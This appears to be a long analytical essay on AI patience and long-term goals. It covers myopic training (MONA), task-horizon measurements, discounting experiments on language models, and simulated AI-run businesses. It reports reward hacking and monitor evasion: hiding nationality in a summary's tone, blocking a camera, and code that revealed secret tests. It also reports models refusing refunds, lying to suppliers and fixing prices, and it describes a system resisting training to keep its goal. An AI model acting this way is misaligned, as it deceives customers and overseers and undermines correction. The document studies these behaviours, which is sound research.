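One reason to expect long-term goals, according to Carlsmith, is that goals do not normally come with a time limit. A system that learns to solve a math problem in five minutes may still want it solved after the five minutes are up. A system may also measure time in its own units, such as clicks. It might learn to finish a job within 100 clicks, which could take a minute in training and a month in an office where people are slow to reply.

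Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that achieving difficult things takes much the same thinking over a day as over ten years, and that nobody knows how to build a system that can think about the distant future without coming to care about it. Critics reply that a system can understand distant consequences and still give them no weight. In the worked example, the planner that expected to be replaced within a year did this. An impatient system also wouldn't necessarily choose to become patient, because a system with a constant discount rate would expect the change to worsen its results now, which are what it cares about.

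The main argument against expecting long-term goals to arise naturally is that training does not reward them and penalizes them whenever they interfere with the task. Carlsmith imagines a system that has five minutes to work on a problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. The letter might make a solution more likely, but the system would get a low score. Developers can also discourage long-term goals deliberately, by offering a system fewer coins now in return for more after the training episode and training it to refuse. This works best before the system understands that it is in training. Afterwards, a system with a long-term goal might refuse the offer to prevent training from changing that goal.

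The argument against training producing long-term goals is strongest where reputation is at stake. A seller that stays honest gives up profit now for profit later, and if the later profit falls outside the episode, training penalizes the sacrifice every time. A long-term goal can survive more easily where pursuing it doesn't reduce reward during the episode. A system might therefore have long-term goals and still treat the company's customers as an impatient manager would.

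Training on longer episodes would lengthen a system's horizon, possibly beyond the end of the episode. Carlsmith suspects that a system trained on month-long episodes would get used to thinking about later consequences and would be more likely to care about results after the month ends, though he admits that part of this intuition is hard to justify.

### Deliberately myopic training

Developers sometimes want a short horizon. A system that can plan over many steps may find a way to raise its reward that its designers never intended and cannot detect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to prevent this with myopic training, which rewards only near-term results. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, has two parts:

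- The algorithm credits each action only with its own immediate reward, as if γ were 0. What happens at later steps never flows back to it.
- An overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be later on, without seeing what it actually leads to, and the algorithm adds this approval to the immediate reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to influence everything that affects its later rewards, whereas MONA limits that incentive to the system's present situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

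Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three artificial environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not their thoroughness. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and bad programs that passed them. The MONA model scored lower on the measured reward, but its programs did better on good tests it had never seen.

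In the second environment, a model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with doubts. The MONA model made about the best decisions possible without using nationality.

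The third was a simple grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so they could score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

These demonstrations are small, with two steps per episode in the language-model environments. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems. MONA also does not prevent misconduct that takes only one step. If a seller can cheat with a single false invoice, the overseer has to recognize the fraud from the invoice itself.

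A company run by a system trained this way would be about as patient as whoever approved the system's actions in training, because the overseer's foresight would replace the system's own. If the chief executive of the middle human-run firm approved actions by their effect on his own stake, the system would learn to act on his R of 27.5% instead of the owners' 14.5%.

The approver's forecasting errors, which can look like impatience, would also carry over. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval in the grid environment, the myopic agent did its job less reliably. A somewhat longer horizon helped, but lengthening the horizon also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

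If a system trained with MONA predicts that a costly repair today will keep a customer for twenty years, but the approver does not, training will not reward the repair. This loses one possible advantage of AI management. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would have had difficulty finding that move. But MONA also gives the system no reason to learn a fraud that takes many steps and that its overseer cannot follow.

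An approver who is shown long-run results to improve its judgment, and who rewards them as they come in, will also reward whatever hidden methods produced them. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan environment on the decision that a second, fixed model made after reading the summary, the system soon learned to signal nationality to that model.

Carlsmith discusses a related approach that aims instead to make the system adopt long-term profit as its own goal. A company could reward the system soon after it acts, according to whether judges think its behaviour is likely to raise long-term profit. If this works, the system could stay patient even when nobody is judging it. But it might just learn to please the judges, who might be unable to tell a strategy that builds a sound business from one that succeeds by harming outsiders.

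### Longer task horizons

The length of task that AI systems can handle is growing quickly, which can look like growing patience. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this length, called the task horizon, mainly on software tasks. In late 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

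A system's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's earlier data, lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours for a 50% success rate, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours, and at about 3 hours for an 80% success rate. A company that wanted a system to run its business would care more about the 80% figure.

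Real work also appears to be harder than test tasks. The Russian technology site iXBT reports OpenAI's figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that METR's measure greatly overstates what AI systems can do in real research. A 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day is hard to reconcile with a horizon of a week.

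Even a perfectly accurate task horizon would not measure patience, because the tests score each task when it is finished. A system never has to accept a lower score on one task to do better on a later one, so a system that gave no weight to anything after the end of a task could still get the highest score. Training systems on longer tasks will lengthen the episodes, but if the systems can do a week of human work in an afternoon, the episodes will lengthen by much less than the human working time.

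An AI system can plan well and still act with little regard for trust, as one of METR's evaluations shows. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests it would have to pass. Its measured task horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the result does not establish that the model has a fixed tendency to cheat.

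### A firm trained on quarterly profit

Suppose a company trains its AI manager on thousands of simulated quarters and rewards it only for each quarter's profit, without discounting. Nothing carries over from one quarter to the next. As in the worked example, cheating earns four times as much as honest trade until customers find out. The table shows the profit for a 13-week quarter, in multiples of one week's honest profit.

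| Customers detect cheating after | Honest all quarter | Cheats from the first day | Honest at first, then cheats until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 13 | 8 | 19 |
| 8 weeks | 13 | 32 | 37 |
| 1 year | 13 | 52 | 52 |

However quickly customers react, the system earns most by cheating so late in the quarter that they can't react before it ends. If customers take two weeks to detect cheating, the system would be honest for eleven weeks and cheat for the last two. A reviewer who looked only at the first eleven weeks would mistake it for a patient firm.

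A system trained this way would be patient within the quarter. It would spend money in week 1 to earn slightly more in week 12, which a manager with a high hurdle rate might refuse to do. But it would have no reason to pay for research or maintenance that earns nothing until the next quarter, so it would learn to cut such spending altogether. The listed firms in Terry's data only trimmed the growth of their research spending to meet a target.

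If the simulation ended at random instead, after 13 weeks on average, the system could not wait until the last weeks to cheat. The ending risk would be 400% a year, and honesty would be more profitable than cheating only if customers detected cheating within about 26 days. With random endings after five years on average, the detection limit would be about 17 months. Episodes that long are practical only in simulation, so the system would learn about reputation from simulated customers, who may forgive or forget more easily than real ones.

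Training rewards these habits, but the finished system might not have all of them. It may have absorbed longer-term aims from human text, or its owners' instructions may override what it learned. It might also be honest without being patient. Carlsmith notes that a system can care about giving an honest answer without caring about the answer's consequences. Such a commitment to honesty would protect a company's reputation whatever the system's horizon, but training on profit alone would weaken that commitment wherever honesty cost money.

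The company could keep quarterly episodes but add the business's value at the end of each quarter to the reward. An honest business with an R of 15% is worth 6.7 years of honest profit, far more than the extra nine months' worth that a full quarter of cheating brings in. This helps only if the valuer can discover cheating before the customers do, because an undetected cheat looks just as valuable as an honest firm. If the valuer marks a cheating business down to nothing, honesty is the better choice when an audit has at least an 11% chance of exposing the fraud. Some business simulations for AI systems base the reward only on the final bank balance, which leaves out the value of the business.

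## Experiments on language models

Researchers can directly test how much weight a finished model gives to later payoffs, which its rewards and training text do not settle. Some ask the model to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, which measures time preference. Others have it play a game in which another round may or may not follow. Because there is almost no wait between rounds, this game measures how the model responds to ending risk. Time preference and ending risk both raise the effective discount rate R, but a model can appear patient in one test and not in the other.

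### Choices between sooner and later money

Psychologists usually describe these choices with a curve on which a payoff x after a delay of D days is worth

x / (1 + kD)

today. A higher k means less patience, and a payoff loses half its value after 1/k days. The curve has the same shape as the one Gabaix and Laibson derived from forecasting errors, so a high k may partly reflect doubt about the future.

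Early tests found that language models were impatient. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked nine models to choose between $0 to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years, repeating each question 100 times. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered sensibly enough to analyse, and all three discounted more steeply than people. Four of the others, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, sometimes chose no money now over money later.

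A more recent study suggests the opposite. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices, such as $31 today or $85 in a week, and compared the results with published figures for people.

| Respondent | k | Delay that halves a payoff | Value today of $100 in a year |
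|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days | $63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days | $52 |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | 77 days | $17 |
| Patients dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 40 days | $10 |

By this measure, Claude and Gemini are about eight times as patient as ordinary people. But few firms discount the future as steeply as people do in questionnaires about small sums. A firm that discounts at 11.5% a year values $100 received a year from now at $89, and one that discounts at 15.7% values it at $85. The models therefore still look less patient than firms.

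The gap between models and firms narrows over longer delays, because the curve implies a yearly rate that falls as the delay grows. A k of 0.0016 implies an average rate of 46% over the first year but only 19% over ten years. The ten-year figure assumes the curve holds far beyond the questionnaire's delays, which run from days to months.

The questionnaire also has only 27 questions, so models with somewhat different preferences can easily get the same k. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B all got exactly the same k, and 25 of each model's 27 answers were consistent with it.

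Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tried to find the exact point at which each of the two Qwen models would switch between the immediate and later sums. They kept the immediate sum fixed and varied the later one, up to 20 times as much. On the questions where Qwen3-4B switched, its median k was 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score and higher than the figure for people. Qwen3-8B had a median k of 0.057, but it switched in only 8 of the 27 questions.

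Asking the smaller model to reason in writing made its answers less sensible. It turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, arguing that immediate money is useful. When it was also playing a heroin-dependent patient, it sometimes argued for taking the money now and then answered "later". Answers like these do not come from a stable discount rate, so the low k from the questionnaire may not predict how the model would respond to different offers.

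### Choices over ten years

Another test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues comes closer to a business decision. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. A decision-maker with a constant discount rate should wait for $100,000 if that rate is below about 17% a year, for $300,000 if it is below about 29%, and for $500,000 if it is below about 34%.

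The table shows how often four models chose to wait when the question set no deadline.

| Model | $100,000 (limit 17%) | $300,000 (limit 29%) | $500,000 (limit 34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 94% | 100% | 94% |

Most of these choices fit a discount rate below 17%, which would put the models within or below the range of human-run firms. GPT-5.4 behaves most like an investor with a rate near 17%, since it did not always wait for $100,000 but always waited for larger sums. The other three may have much lower rates, or they may simply favour the long-term option. A smaller later sum would have helped separate these explanations, because all the firms in the earlier estimates would also wait for $100,000.

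The order of the options strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to wait 94% of the time when the sooner payment came first and 17% of the time when the later payment came first. Its average of 55% therefore mostly reflects a habit of picking the second option, not moderate patience. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same habit. Changing the order shifted how often Claude Opus 4.7 chose to wait by only four percentage points.

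### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested models from different periods. Ross and colleagues tested models released by early 2024, several of which could not handle the questions. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025, scoring each model's patience, the consistency of its choices, and its competence at a similar task with one clear goal. Newer models were generally more consistent and more competent, which makes their patience scores more meaningful. Fish and colleagues also argue that Ross and colleagues' screening test measured consistency more than competence.

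The wording of the question may matter less than its structure. Fish and colleagues tried 36 versions of the prompt and found little effect on the patience score. They cite Goli and Singh's earlier work on whether a model's choices depend on the language of the question, such as German or Mandarin. But changing the order of the options reversed most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices, and varying the later sum made Qwen3-4B look several times less patient.

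People discount large amounts less steeply than small ones, so the human comparison also depends on the sums used. Ross and colleagues used $1,000, while the questionnaire used much smaller amounts. A model with the same k in both tests could therefore look impatient compared with people in the $1,000 test but patient compared with people who took the questionnaire.

A model's answers may also depend on the role it is given. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen models to answer as a patient dependent on heroin, k rose by about 60% in the questionnaire. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing in the same role, it chose the later payment in 22 of 27 questions. It wrote that waiting would help its recovery, and once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately.

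Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 behaved differently when it played a person of a given age than when it advised one. The comparison involved gambles rather than delays, but it suggests that a model's advice to a manager may poorly predict what it would do as the manager.

### How far instructions change the choice

An AI-run organization would not have to rely on a model's default preferences if the model followed instructions about how patient to be. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. They gave each model lists of small choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and estimated a discount factor from the point at which it switched to the later payment.

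The discount factor could shift by at most 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, the two models in the test with explicit reasoning ability, came close to that shift. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented, and Grok-3 gave the same answer whatever the instruction.

The two models that followed the instruction also became more patient when given the role of a finance minister and less patient when given a national disaster scenario. When told only to act as an AI agent, they favoured later payments.

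The sums were tiny, and the test could not measure discount rates as low as those that matter for firms. Someone indifferent between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks discounts at about 67% a year, so even the most impatient firm in the earlier estimates would give the most patient answer available. The test can therefore show that a model follows an instruction to be patient, but not that it would discount at 8% or 16% when told to use that rate.

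Deadlines work better, at least for recent models. In some of their ten-year investment questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues said that only results within a set period would count. When that period was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 payment could arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it every time, and GPT-5.4 chose it at least 97% of the time. But with a two-year limit, Qwen3-4B chose the payment that would arrive too late 82% of the time.

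Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that Claude models follow a crude rule of choosing the short-term option whenever the limit is below ten years. The evidence is weak for Claude Opus 4.7, because a model that understood the problem would also switch at ten years. There is more reason to suspect the smaller Claude models, because the order of the options influenced their choices again at limits of 20 and 50 years.

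A model that follows a deadline strictly could make a business less honest. An owner might mean a five-year plan as a rough guide, but a model that ignored everything after year five would look slightly less far ahead than the 5.4 years needed to make honesty profitable in the worked example.

Someone with access to a model's internal workings can also change its preference without instructing it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern of numbers to the calculations in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. At a suitable strength, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but higher strengths made the model's writing worse. The method changes how often the model prefers the long term, but nobody has shown that it can set a chosen discount rate.

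### When cooperation pays in a repeated game

Unlike the money choices, repeated prisoner's dilemmas involve a partner who could be cheated. Researchers can vary the continuation probability, which is the chance of another round.

In the usual version, each player earns 3 in a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose that a player's partner will respond to any defection by defecting for good, and let δ be the continuation probability. Then

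value of cooperating = 3 / (1 - δ)

value of defecting = 5 + δ / (1 - δ)

Cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least (5 - 3)/(5 - 1), or one half. A player restrained by reputation should cooperate much more above this threshold than below it. But constant defection can also be an equilibrium above the threshold.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used these payoffs in tournaments between language models and simple programmed strategies, such as copying the partner's last move. They told each model the chance that the game would end after each round and instructed it to maximize its total score. After each of several phases, higher-scoring strategies gained copies and weak ones lost them.

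| Chance of ending after each round | Continuation probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts, mostly cooperating when the continuation probability was above one half and almost always defecting when it was below. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating even when the game would probably end at once, and it had disappeared from that tournament by the third phase.

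GPT-4o mini's cooperation may have risen to 96% because the games were shorter, not because it became more trusting. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, a game lasted only 1.3 rounds on average, so most of the model's moves were opening moves. In longer games it had more chances to retaliate against partners who defected. Notably, it kept opening with cooperation even though the game would probably end after the first round.

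The model that disappeared had earned only slightly less than Gemini, 2.17 per move compared with 2.21, but the rule for adding and removing copies magnified differences in earnings. A market that magnified small differences in profit as strongly could drive out an honest firm that was only a little less profitable.

The models produced written reasons for their moves. In a sample from the tournament with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 63% of the time when its reasons mentioned how long the game might last and 82% of the time when they did not. GPT-4o mini tended to cooperate more when its reasons mentioned the game's possible length. In one case, its reasons mentioned the 75% chance of ending, but it still cooperated to build trust. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning influences the moves. The association fits that view, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues found contradictions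 in Qwen3-4B, which show that a model's written reasons do not always match its choice.

Information about the continuation probability changed Gemini's conduct but not GPT-4o mini's. This contrast is useful because both models received the same prompt, although Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and developers have since replaced these small models.

### Comparison with people

Dal Bó's laboratory experiment provides a human benchmark. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated it with six models under similar rules but different payoffs. With these payoffs, steady cooperation required a continuation probability of at least 0.54. The table shows the share of cooperative choices.

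| Player | No further round | Continuation probability 0.5 | Continuation probability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Average of six models | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 1% |

When each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, people and models cooperated equally often on average. But people cooperated four times as often as they did when no further round was possible, while the models' average barely changed. Individual models also differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always cooperated and DeepSeek-R1 almost never did, and the chance of another round had little effect on either.

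Constant defection by o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is hard to interpret. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and defection is the right answer in a single-round game. They may have applied that answer to the repeated game, where it no longer held. They may also have predicted that their partners would defect, which would make defection sensible at any continuation probability. Or they may have failed to account for the value of later rounds, like the one-step reasoners in Kang's experiment.

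Zheng and colleagues also told the models to imagine being undergraduates in a research project, so the results may partly reflect how the models portray students.

### Games with a known last round

In theory, players who know which round is the last won't cooperate in any round, and the same is true of a firm with a known closing date. Zheng and colleagues compared games of one, two and four rounds with games of uncertain length that had the same average number of rounds.

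| Average length | People, uncertain end | People, known end | Models, uncertain end | Models, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 rounds | 27% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 rounds | 38% | 21% | 38% | 24% |

In the four-round comparison, both people and models cooperated more when the game's end was uncertain. The people seem to have been responding to the prospect of future rounds, because the difference disappeared when the game had only one round.

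The models' cooperation rates differed by 17 percentage points between two versions of the one-round game, even though the incentives were identical. One prompt announced a single round, while the other described a chance of continuing and set that chance to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 38% of the time with the first prompt and 100% with the second. Mentioning the possibility of continuing seems to have encouraged cooperation, and this effect is large enough to account for the whole 14-point difference in the four-round games.

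These results suggest that AI managers would differ in how they respond to a planned replacement date. In games with a known end, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated at most 3% of the time, however many rounds were played, so as managers they would probably take any profitable chance to cheat before they left. GPT-4o cooperated 22% of the time in a single round and 47% of the time over four rounds, so it did not follow the backward argument for defecting in every round. It could still have defected more towards the end, because the 47% is an average over all four rounds.

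Each model apparently made only about 32 choices in the one-round games, so a difference of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### Reputation among strangers

The prisoner's dilemmas above test whether a model behaves well towards a partner it may meet again. A firm's reputation must also reach customers who have never dealt with it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game in which one agent can give up an amount c to provide another with a larger benefit b, and the two never meet again. Each agent alternates between giving and receiving, so a helpful agent can benefit only if others hear about its conduct and reward it.

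If everyone can see what an agent has done, cooperation can be an equilibrium when

discount factor ≥ c / b

An agent that helps another gives up c now for the prospect of receiving b in the next round, so helping is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least c/b. For example, if c is 1 and b is 5, the discount factor must be at least 0.2. Truthful gossip can support cooperation under the same condition. If nobody learns about past conduct, or if agents know the number of rounds, self-interested agents always defect in equilibrium.

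Zhu and colleagues gave agents a public channel where the recipient could report what the other agent had done, in tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Without this channel, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time, and GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time. This gossip raised cooperation across the games they studied, and agents gradually stopped helping those that kept defecting. Agents could check what they heard against their own experience, which limited the damage from false reports.

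Reasoning models followed the incentives more closely than ordinary chat models. They withheld help when they had nothing to gain and gave it when a good reputation would bring later rewards, while chat models sometimes helped even with nothing to gain. This suggests that reasoning can make a model respond to future rewards instead of simply making it selfish, which is more encouraging for reputation as an incentive to help than the results for o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

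However, the prompts told the agents to maximize their own long-term benefit, and each agent reviewed its situation before acting. In some versions, the agents also learned which strategies theory recommends. A business could set up its AI manager the same way, but the results do not show that models would reason like this without such prompting.

### Partners who forgive too easily

AI-run organizations will be buyers as well as sellers, so it matters how models react when someone cheats them. Payne and Alloui-Cros measured this in a tournament between three language models, a program designed to infer its partner's type, and random players. The game had a 10% chance of ending after each round.

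The table uses their figures to estimate how much a player would earn by defecting in every round. Steady cooperation earns 3 per round. The last column gives the continuation probability above which steady cooperation earns more than constant defection.

| Partner | Cooperates right after a partner cheats it | Cooperates after both defect | Long-run earnings of a constant cheat, per round | Continuation probability needed |
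|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that never forgives | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 15% | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 40% | 3.1 | None is high enough |

Against Claude 3 Haiku, a partner that always cheated would earn slightly more than an honest one, even in the long run. A seller facing such buyers would have no reason to be honest, however patient it was.

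The estimate assumes that each model's choice depends only on the previous round. In the tournament the models saw up to 20 earlier moves, so they would probably cooperate less with a partner that always defects than these figures imply. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed similar tolerance in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. It cooperated in 99% of its choices at a continuation probability of 0.75, although its partners probably included models that almost always defected.

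Some forgiveness is useful when the evidence of cheating is noisy. The forgiving models did well when paired with other cooperative models, and Claude 3 Haiku finished ahead of GPT-4o mini in the three-model tournament. A buyer could keep this benefit by forgiving one or two failures and then leaving. A company could write that rule into its purchasing software instead of relying on the model's tendency to forgive.

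### Stated patience and actual conduct

A model that prefers later payments may still rarely cooperate in a repeated game. DeepSeek-Reasoner favoured later payments when Mazyaki and colleagues told it to act as an AI agent. Zheng and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 through the same service, and it cooperated in only 1% of its choices even when there was a 75% chance of another round. The two teams may have used different releases, and their prompts were very different. Still, the model's patience about money would not have been enough reason to trust it, as a manager, to protect a business relationship.

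Mazyaki and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers about money and responded to instructions in the opposite direction from the one intended, yet it cooperated more than DeepSeek-R1 in every version of the game. If GPT-4o had no consistent way of weighing later payoffs, its cooperation cannot have come from weighing them carefully.

A model that cooperates regardless of how likely the relationship is to continue is not doing so to protect its reputation. It may have learned in training that cooperation is polite or right. This can make it a more dependable partner than a patient but selfish model, because it will also behave well when nobody is watching and when the relationship is about to end. But customers cannot strengthen this kind of honesty by paying a higher price or detecting cheating sooner, and they depend on the next version of the model having the same habit.

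The honesty condition describes a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash much better. Gemini cooperated when the future was worth protecting and defected when it was not, so customers could influence its behavior by changing what it stood to lose. They would also have to watch for anything that shortened its future. A supplier run by such a model might deal honestly for years, then start cheating when its owner announced that the business would probably close.

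## Businesses run by AI, simulated and real

Several research groups now let language models run simulated companies for months of simulated time. The models set prices, buy stock and answer complaints, and some lie, fix prices and refuse refunds. Whether this conduct reflects impatience depends on how the simulation treats the future. Every simulation ends, and the model usually knows when, so simulations should reveal a model that deals honestly only until it learns the business will close.

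If only the final bank balance counts, the best plan is to cheat too late for customers to react, just as it is for the firm trained on quarterly profit. In a 500-day simulation where customers take 30 days to notice cheating, even a perfectly patient manager would do best by cheating for the last 30 days. Cheating on the first day suggests impatience or poor foresight. But if customers never react to cheating, even a perfectly patient manager has no financial reason to be honest on any day.

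### How the simulations treat the future

In *Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco AI-testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs one simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales. None of these depends on how the model treated earlier customers. Andon Labs tells the model in its prompt that only the bank balance after one year matters and that potential profits do not count.

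*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. In the simulation, neglecting customers slows the arrival of new ones, because dissatisfied customers damage the company's reputation. The score is the cash left at the end.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers, which trade with one another for 90 days. Each model keeps a record of its dealings and can refuse to trade with a firm that treated it badly. The score is net income, with unsold stock valued at cost or recent market price, whichever is lower.

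The last column of the table shows how much of a steady business's value would fall within the period covered by each simulation, for an owner with an effective discount rate R of 15%.

| Simulation | Does cheating reduce later trade? | Length | What counts | Share of the business's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | No known effect on customers | 1 year | Bank balance | 14% |
| CEO-Bench | Yes, through satisfaction and reputation | 500 days | Cash | 19% |
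| CoffeeBench | Only if the other firms' models react | 90 days | Net income, with leftover stock valued | 4% |

An owner like this would get 86% of a vending machine's value after the first year, but Vending-Bench 2 doesn't count that value. A model that followed the benchmark's instructions perfectly would therefore manage the machine much less patiently than the median human-run firm.

### Refunds and invented quotes

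In the Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The July 2026 games matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reported final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

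Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). If the $655 covers the same six games, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance. These totals come from a press article with at least one error. It gives Opus 5's average of $11,182 as a result of the competitive games, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists it as the average for solo runs.

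In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. It seems to have been right, since a refund reduced its balance and there is no sign that an unhappy customer bought less afterwards or warned anyone else. A manager that cared only about profit would have refused the refunds even if it valued next year's profit as much as today's. The refusals suggest that Opus 5 gave little weight to customers for their own sake, at least in a game, but they are not evidence of how patient it is.

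The models also lie to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. On day 6 of a solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas. It had paid $1.35, and its current supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 invented a price history with prices about a fifth lower than it had paid. xAI's Grok 4.7 understated a wholesaler's price on day 303 to get a better offer from a competitor.

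Some of these lies came early in the year, so the approaching end cannot explain them all. The lies are still weak evidence of impatience, because the models had little reason to expect suppliers to find out, and a lie that is never discovered is profitable at any discount rate. Chen and colleagues criticize Vending-Bench on similar grounds. Language models play its suppliers, and they can reward promises that a real supplier would not believe.

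Models could still score well without lying. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied in Andon Labs' tests, has the highest average solo balance, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and averaged $14,428, and Opus 5.5 also lied and averaged $9,235. The research organization Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Astra earned only about a quarter of that, so better management might have brought in far more than lying did.

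### Broken truces

The Arena's price truces are a better test of patience because the other seller is a model that can retaliate. Customers almost always choose the machine with the lowest prices, so a seller that breaks a truce can win many sales immediately. But it loses the profit from high prices once its rivals respond.

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. According to TechRepublic, it broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It once noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up products or setting minimum prices.

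This looks like a manager preferring a quick gain to a lasting arrangement. But the totals do not show how many truces each model made, and a model that makes more truces has more to break. Timing also matters, because in theory any selfish seller who knows the end date will break a truce in the last week. Breaking one in the second month suggests that the seller gave little weight to the remaining ten months.

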